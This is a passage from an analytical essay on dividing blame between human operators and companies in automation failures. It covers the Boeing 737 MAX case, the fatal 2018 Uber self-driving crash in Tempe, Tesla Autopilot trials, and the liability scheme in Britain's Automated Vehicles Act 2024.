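According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department declared in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. The company agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department signed a new agreement not to prosecute, and Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing was to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. A lawyer for the victims' families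 wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor thought the agreement was against the public interest but saw no legal basis for blocking it.

The families lost their challenge in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's ruling, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That wording still describes the cause as something the pilots lacked, although the charge was about what Boeing's employees had concealed. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

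In a civil case in August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on Flight 302, heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). A Chicago jury awarded the family $29 million (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*).

Pilots demanded better information. The American Airlines pilots' union confronted Boeing officials about MCAS in November 2018, before the second crash, but the company would not concede that the design was at fault or that pilots needed significant training. The design and the training changed only after regulators grounded the MAX. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and pilots had to train in a simulator.

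### Was Mark Forkner a scapegoat?

Forkner is the only person prosecutors have tried over the MAX. The 2021 agreement attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. A grand jury indicted Forkner that October. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and the House committee's evidence partly supports this. The plan to play down MCAS dated from 2013, and the whole programme aimed to avoid simulator training. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Forkner had not designed the system or chosen to rely on a single sensor, and his defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign.

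He did play a part, however. In messages from November 2016, he described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator and said he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out, this time from its own report on pilot training. He knew about the problem and had the chance to correct the record, which is more control than either crew had over the design.

Boeing settled on terms that confined the wrongdoing to two employees well below its leadership, and a jury then acquitted Forkner, the one who stood trial. The acquittal does not prove that Boeing set out to make him take the blame. If Boeing did use him to protect its executives, "scapegoat" describes him better than "moral crumple zone", because he was never supposed to supervise MCAS in flight, as the pilots in the two crashes were.

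## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a prosecuted safety driver

Unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, Rafaela Vasquez knew she was supervising a machine that might fail. Uber employed her as a safety driver, someone who sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over when it goes wrong. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, her car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and she is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

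### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own driving system. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and the video of its driver. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg.

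| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
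| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, for about four seconds the system tracked a woman walking towards the car's lane without predicting that she would enter it.

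By then, only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. When a hazard required harder braking than the limit allowed, the system held off braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over. Uber called this "action suppression", and the driver got no signal that it had begun. After that second, the system would brake at the limit only if doing so would prevent the crash, not merely to make the impact less severe. The car had slowed to 39 mph largely because it was approaching a planned right turn.

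The alert nominally handed control to the driver, but it gave her only a fifth of a second's warning, too little for anyone to use. Uber's design therefore depended on her having already seen the danger herself.

### The safeguards Uber removed

Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not react. On Uber's cars it switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The companies' stated reasons were that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

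After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well its system works. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed track, and the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later solved the technical obstacles too, by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

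Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both tasks to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), which draws on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, describes managers urging operators to "crush miles". Some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that a lone driver would typically test only more mature software. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to bring back the second operator.

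Uber also did little to monitor the drivers it now sent out alone. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. One of those dismissed had designed the poster in the Tempe garage that warned drivers not to use their phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, though Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

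The industry had seen this problem before. In 2013 Google let employees test its self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep on the highway, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

### Whether a watchful driver would have stopped in time

Even a careful driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her, because the car was still coming out of a bend. The car reached the straight stretch of road 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before hitting her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

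That estimate may be a little generous. Someone supervising an automated car must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so a watchful driver could have spent part of those seconds waiting. The human-factors consultant Marc Green also objects on his website, Visual Expert, that the Tempe police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive.

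These doubts are only a partial defence of Vasquez, because she was not watching the road. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her personal phone streamed the talent show The Voice for the whole trip.

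Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In 2018, however, she had told investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat. If her lawyers' account is correct, part of the distraction came from her job, but her eyes were off the road either way.

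### What "probable cause" means

In November 2019 the NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management. The board also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

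The NTSB's finding did not establish legal fault. The agency investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and federal regulations state that its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Unlike a trial, these investigations have no opposing parties, and a claimant cannot use the report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. A person's failure can cause an accident even if they have a good excuse or other people are more at fault.

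The wording still makes it easy to mistake a ranking of causes for a ranking of blame. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor, after an analysis that rightly stressed how a supervisor's vigilance fades. The board had called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and written that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Typical behaviour can cause a crash, so the board did not contradict itself. But Green is right to question the ranking, because if a lapse is typical, the company that failed to plan for it could as reasonably be named the main cause as the employee who lapsed. Two months earlier, the same board had criticised Boeing for relying on pilots to react as the company expected.

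Board member Bruce Landsberg spread the criticism more evenly in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and faulted Vasquez for using her phone even though she knew the rule against it. He also saw automation complacency in Uber's managers, who had dropped the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

### From the police chief's remarks to a guilty plea

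The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir thought Uber "would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the driver. By the end of that day, the police had a warrant for Vasquez's phone that named vehicular manslaughter as the crime under investigation. They soon published the dashcam video, in which the road looks much darker than it did to the NTSB investigators who went there at night.

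Uber made a similar argument in private. Wired reports that three days after the crash, the company's representatives told police and federal investigators that the system had detected Herzberg but that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. The company did pay for Vasquez's defence lawyer, and within days it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. In June 2018 the police released the streaming records and called the crash "entirely avoidable". The press then shifted its attention from Uber to Vasquez and her old criminal conviction, and she read online comments that insulted her for being transgender.

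The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She thought the video probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, and the case went back to Maricopa County. A month later, investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit.

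Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Based on the NTSB's figures, a driver who was watching the road would have had longer than an instant, which partly answers this question.

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told him that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber also wanted her to record unusual events on a tablet, but she had not needed to use it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. According to NHPR, he argued that a crash had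 been only a matter of time once Uber sent her out without a second employee. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty and Uber settled with the victim's family, no jury decided how to divide the fault between her and Uber.

Her offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her three years of probation. The probation was due to end in July 2026, but news outlets do not seem to have reported whether she completed it or whether the court reduced the offence.

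### How much of the blame was hers

Vasquez deserves a larger share of the blame than the pilots of Flight 447 or the 737 MAX, who had to diagnose confusing faults. She only had to see a person on a lit road and press the brake, which would have given her control immediately. Her training had included dummies that stepped into the car's path, and she told investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers while testing.

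Bainbridge's work on vigilance offers a partial excuse. The attention of a driver who is alone at night, on a loop she has completed more than 70 times, will probably start to drift, and it would be unfair to convict her for that. Putting on a television show is harder to excuse. The stream began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so that evening's boredom cannot explain it, although months of uneventful driving may have made it seem safe. Flavio Beltran, the poster designer whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photo at the wheel, told Wired that her lapse was far worse than his own.

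Uber had more control than Vasquez, and had it for months. It trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers but used software that did not account for them. It disabled one automatic safeguard, delayed another, and relied on one person's attention, even though its own disciplinary records showed that drivers' attention was failing. Arizona's criminal law differs from France's. A prosecutor could still have adapted the French court's argument about training in the Flight 447 case to the missing second operator or the disabled collision warning, but Polk gave no sign of having considered this.

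Vasquez is therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. Probation for endangerment seems roughly proportionate to what she did, but it is hard to justify prosecuting only her. She also waited more than five years for the case to end, lived for months in cheap motels to avoid reporters, and says that a Taco Bell told her to reapply once her legal problems had settled down.

### What changed for later safety drivers

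Uber stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two people. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift behind the wheel and had to take a break after two. Uber had laid off Vasquez's colleagues in Tempe in May, before these rules took effect.

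The company also made the car less dependent on its driver. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed action suppression, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg.

Uber also began requiring drivers to sign the phone and disciplinary policies individually. The NTSB welcomed this as normal industry practice. A signature may remind drivers of the rules, but it does nothing to keep them alert on the road, and it makes them easier to blame after another crash.

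Pennsylvania published guidance for testing self-driving cars in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Companies seeking the state's approval to test above 25 mph needed either a second operator or extra training for a lone one. The guidance was voluntary, but by November 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania was using two people. Arizona had added no requirements for cars with a driver inside, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

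## Tesla Autopilot: dividing blame between driver and manufacturer

Tesla customers who use Autopilot do much the same job as Vasquez, whom Uber paid and trained to watch its test car, but they get no training beyond a screen and a manual. On the Tesla models discussed here, Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes such systems as "Level 2". They steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and stays legally responsible for the driving.

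### What Tesla told drivers and what the car let them do

In the manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". But drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on two-lane country roads with stop signs. The car measured their attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes owners wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel to fool the sensor. Drivers who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until they shifted into park and back into drive.

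People learn to do just enough to satisfy this kind of monitoring. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who had each driven a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond to the first reminder, so fewer warnings escalated, but many kept doing other things between reminders.

Tesla's publicity also encouraged drivers to relax. A 2016 commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2017 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a TED audience that owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove in about two years. Tesla also issued many warnings, and in December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for the company in a suit by investors. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the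 judges noted Tesla had said the technology needed an attentive driver. Drivers therefore heard both messages, and each trip without incident made the optimistic one more believable.

### The Gardena prosecution

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The freeway ends there and becomes a boulevard with traffic lights, so the car had just entered a road unsuited to Autosteer after leaving one that suited it.

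Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. He was probably the first driver in the United States to face felony charges over a crash involving a widely sold driver-assistance system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had registered a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed that Riad had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. The court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, but the victims' families sued both it and Riad.

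Riad deserved much of the blame, because any driver can see that a freeway is ending and that a light is red. But the car checked for a hand on the wheel, and by that measure he was paying attention. The criminal case could determine only whether he was guilty, not whether the carmaker shared the fault. A civil jury in Florida was able to assign fault to both a driver and the carmaker.

### Eleven seconds on Card Sound Road

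George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019 to help with his 100-mile commute between Boca Raton and his home in Key Largo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by Judge Beth Bloom before trial, describes his drive on 25 April 2019 based on largely undisputed facts. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph. This suspended Autopilot's limit while the car continued to steer itself. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

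The driver was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact with a visual alert, which was of little use because the driver was reaching for the floor. The Tesla struck the Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

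McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that distance gave him about 11 seconds to react, several times as long as Vasquez had.

### The plaintiffs' case

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and took Tesla to trial. They argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee's inattention. They said Tesla should have used geofencing, which restricts a feature to suitable roads, and a camera to check where the driver was looking. They also thought the emergency brakes should have responded to obstacles outside the car's lane.

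McGee's record was the plaintiffs' best evidence. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart, and had often pulled over, reset the car and carried on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts believed that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

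The evidence about what McGee believed is mixed. He knew the car was not self-driving and would not stop at signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom refused, partly for that reason, to treat his admissions as proof that he was solely responsible. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's predictions, though he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before trial, so the verdict concerns Autopilot's design and warnings and does not establish that Tesla's advertising misled McGee.

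### Tesla's case

In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". The company noted that more than 70 models then offered driver assistance, but only a Cadillac with a hands-free system used geofencing, and only four cars monitored the driver with a camera. Carmakers designed emergency braking to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because a car that braked for objects beside the road would often brake unnecessarily and might be hit from behind. Tesla said its car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot operate the brakes.

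Tesla also denied that better monitoring would have helped. The car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and he had driven through this junction dozens of times, always braking for the stop sign himself.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that Tesla might have reduced its legal risk by selling the car without driver assistance, even though such features can save lives. This is because the plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed geofencing and cameras, not that every car did. The brief also warns that juries will judge old designs by newer standards.

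The comparison with other carmakers is a reasonable defence on geofencing and emergency braking. It is a weaker defence of the short lockout, because Tesla already had a record of McGee's misuse and could have responded to it without a new sensor. The 20 seconds of steering-wheel data also help the plaintiffs, because they show that the monitor classed McGee as attentive while he was groping on the floor.

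Tesla has a better argument on causation. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have been holding his phone without Autopilot. Still, the car kept steering while he looked away, and he might have been less willing to reach down if it had not. He had pressed the accelerator no more than 20 percent of the way, which leaves Autopilot engaged. The argument for blaming only the driver is stronger for a fatal crash in Texas, where the driver pressed the pedal all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

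McGee deserved most of the blame, judging by how much control he actually had. He had the authority, the skill and plenty of time to stop, and he needed only to look up. If the jury had accepted Tesla's claim that he deserved all the blame, he would have become a moral crumple zone to some extent.

### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share followed from the percentages:

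| | Total compensatory damages | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67 percent comes to $86.43 million, but the judgment does not order anyone to pay it. Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, and McGee was no longer being sued. The plaintiffs keep whatever he paid to settle.

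The jury then ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought the company's total damages to $242.57 million. The electric-car news site Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and its supporters filed briefs on 9 July. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

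Much of the appeal concerns the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom multiplied the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million, while the Chamber of Commerce multiplies only Tesla's share, which would allow $127.71 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the award cut to three times Tesla's share if the court does not throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

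The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, wants the punitive damages removed. It cites Tesla, Inc. v. Banner, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It argues that a carmaker should not face punitive damages if it met industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly at fault. The last condition would give manufacturers a strong reason to blame the driver. A company would avoid punitive damages, however badly it had behaved, if it persuaded a jury to put 51 percent of the fault on the driver.

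### Whether percentages cure the problem

Dividing fault corrects part of the problem Elish described. The jury could find McGee at fault without clearing Tesla, and its verdict made Tesla's share of the blame public. Reaching that verdict required evidence that few drivers could obtain for themselves. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.

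But the percentages have to add up to 100, whereas one party can become more to blame without the other becoming less so. If McGee had also been drunk, the jury would probably have raised his share and lowered Tesla's, even though Tesla would have designed the same car and ignored the same 23 strikeouts.

The jurors' intuitions may also favour the machine. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, found that people judging hypothetical crashes under shared human and machine control blamed the machine less when both had made an error. Later results conflict. In 2022, Beckers and colleagues found that people mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid, while Liu and Du reported that people blamed the automation more than the human.

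The liability system also works better for bystanders than for drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. If McGee had died in the same crash, Tesla could have owed nothing, even with the same finding about its design.

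Most cases never produce a percentage split of fault because Tesla settles them. It settled another in September 2026, as reported in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). No civil verdict divides a criminal conviction such as Riad's between driver and manufacturer. Britain has passed a law to protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself, but it applies only to vehicles authorised as self-driving, which excludes cars with Level 2 systems.

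Dividing fault mostly determines how much Tesla pays for the problem. Without punitive damages, it would owe $42.57 million, less than the settlement it refused, and it could treat such sums as a cost of selling the feature. Punitive damages make it more expensive to leave a known weakness in place, so the appeal matters more than the 67–33 split of fault.

Regulators have changed the product more directly. After the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and stricter limits on drivers who misuse Autosteer. In 2024, NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive rules on where drivers could use Autopilot, and it opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

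## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: a law that shields the person in the driving seat

The Florida jury divided the blame for McGee's crash more than six years after it happened. In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British Parliament tried to settle such questions in advance. Once the relevant parts are in force, a person at the wheel of an authorised self-driving car will commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. Instead, a company will answer to the government for how the car drives. Much of the scheme comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms.

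### Why the Commissions wanted a sharp line

The Law Commissions started from the same problem as Bainbridge, that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it. They wrote that "humans either pay attention or they do not", so the law should not let someone look away from the road and still hold them responsible for what happens on it. They also had a commercial reason, since users who feared prosecution would watch the road anyway and gain little from a car that drove itself.

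Some other countries expect more of the user. In Germany, drivers may divert their attention but must take over when "obvious circumstances" require it, and German legislators suggested these might include important road signs and bad weather. French law expects the user to make way for emergency vehicles. The Society of Automotive Engineers expects users of systems it classes as "Level 3", which let people stop watching the road, to respond to a burst tyre. The Commissions pointed out that even fully attentive drivers often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts.

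The Commissions had "grave reservations" about all such exceptions. A list of things the user must notice might reflect what the car cannot handle, regardless of whether a distracted person could. They warned that these duties "could be used to blame human users for failures within the ADS" (automated driving system). This warning is very close to Elish's concern, and it is the best evidence that the British scheme is a deliberate attempt to prevent moral crumple zones.

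The Act therefore counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

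Vasquez, Riad and McGee would not have qualified for immunity, because their cars needed someone to watch the road. The Act protects people in the driving seat only when it relieves them of supervising the car.

### The user-in-charge and the company

A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in an authorised car, in a position to control it, while the car drives itself. Under section 47 of the Act, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. For other purposes the law still treats them as the driver.

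Users must hold a licence and be sober, because they may have to take over. The Law Commissions also wanted them to remain responsible for insurance, the car's condition, its load, children's seat belts, tolls and reporting accidents. They would also be responsible for illegal parking if they walked away from the car. The Commissions recommended banning users from sleeping or using a handheld phone, at least at first. Users could check email on a built-in screen, as long as it switched off when they had to drive.

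A user loses the immunity by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment so that it drives itself where it should not. The Commissions imagined someone blowing a hairdryer on a temperature sensor to fool a system designed not to work in freezing weather, which resembles Tesla owners wedging oranges into their steering wheels. A user who makes an honest mistake about when to use the system keeps the immunity. French law protects drivers only if they followed the terms of use, but the Commissions feared that under such a rule manufacturers would write ever longer terms to shift responsibility onto users. They argued that it should be impossible to switch on the system in rain too heavy for it.

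Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, whose name appears on a public register. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the self-driving standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Commissions also wanted a regulator that could impose civil penalties and would concentrate on preventing a repetition. An injured person would claim directly from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault.

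This arrangement may disappoint victims' families. The Commissions noted a strong public desire to criminalise bad driving that kills people, yet a fatal error by an authorised car might lead to no conviction. The law still names in advance a company that must answer for the driving, so this is not a responsibility gap in the full sense. The Commissions also recommended criminal offences for companies that misrepresent or withhold safety information, with liability for senior managers. Such offences would address the kind of concealment for which American prosecutors charged Boeing.

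Some authorised cars will not need a user-in-charge. Their occupants are passengers, and a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Commissions wanted an organisation to be responsible for this, rather than an individual watching a screen in a control room, because only the organisation can provide reliable connections, training and a manageable workload.

### The transition demand

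A "transition demand" is a signal from the car that the user must take control by the end of a set period. Section 7 of the Act requires the government to set rules that, as far as is reasonably practicable, give the user enough time to prepare and take over. Users with disabilities must be able to perceive the signal, so the Commissions recommended vibrations as well as sounds and lights. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout the period, give another signal when it ends, and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

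The Act does not set the length of the period. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways set a minimum of ten seconds, about fifty times the warning that Uber's car gave Vasquez. The Law Commissions found no reliable evidence for a single figure, because the time people need depends on the road, their alertness and what they were doing. They expected each company to show that its own period was long enough.

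If the user did not respond, the Commissions expected the car to at least make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They decided against requiring it to always move out of traffic before stopping, because some motorways have no hard shoulder and even a human driver could not always do so.

### One red light, five outcomes

Suppose the government has authorised a car to drive itself on town streets, with a transition period of ten seconds. The user is reading email on the built-in screen when the car runs a red light.

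| When the car runs the light | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Before any transition demand | The company |
| Six seconds after the demand, with the car still driving itself | The company |
| Six seconds after the demand, just after the user has taken the wheel | The company, if the car caused the problem and the user drove as well as one could reasonably expect; otherwise the user |
| After the ten seconds, with no response from the user | The user, unless the car failed to handle the missed handover as its authorisation required |
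| At a later junction, with the user driving normally | The user |

The Law Commissions first proposed that a user who had just taken the wheel would have a defence only if a competent and careful driver "could not" have avoided the offence. Several respondents thought this too strict. Connected Places Catapult, a British transport innovation centre, pointed out that someone who looks up to find a collision imminent will probably grab the wheel before understanding the situation. The Commissions accepted this and widened the defence. Under the Act, the test is whether the person's driving fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", so a court can consider that they had been driving for only a second.

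A user who ignores the demand to take over still keeps their immunity if the car breached the rules on dealing safely with a missed handover. A car that drives through a red light because nobody took over has hardly dealt with it safely. The user needs only enough evidence to raise the issue of a breach, and the prosecution must then disprove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

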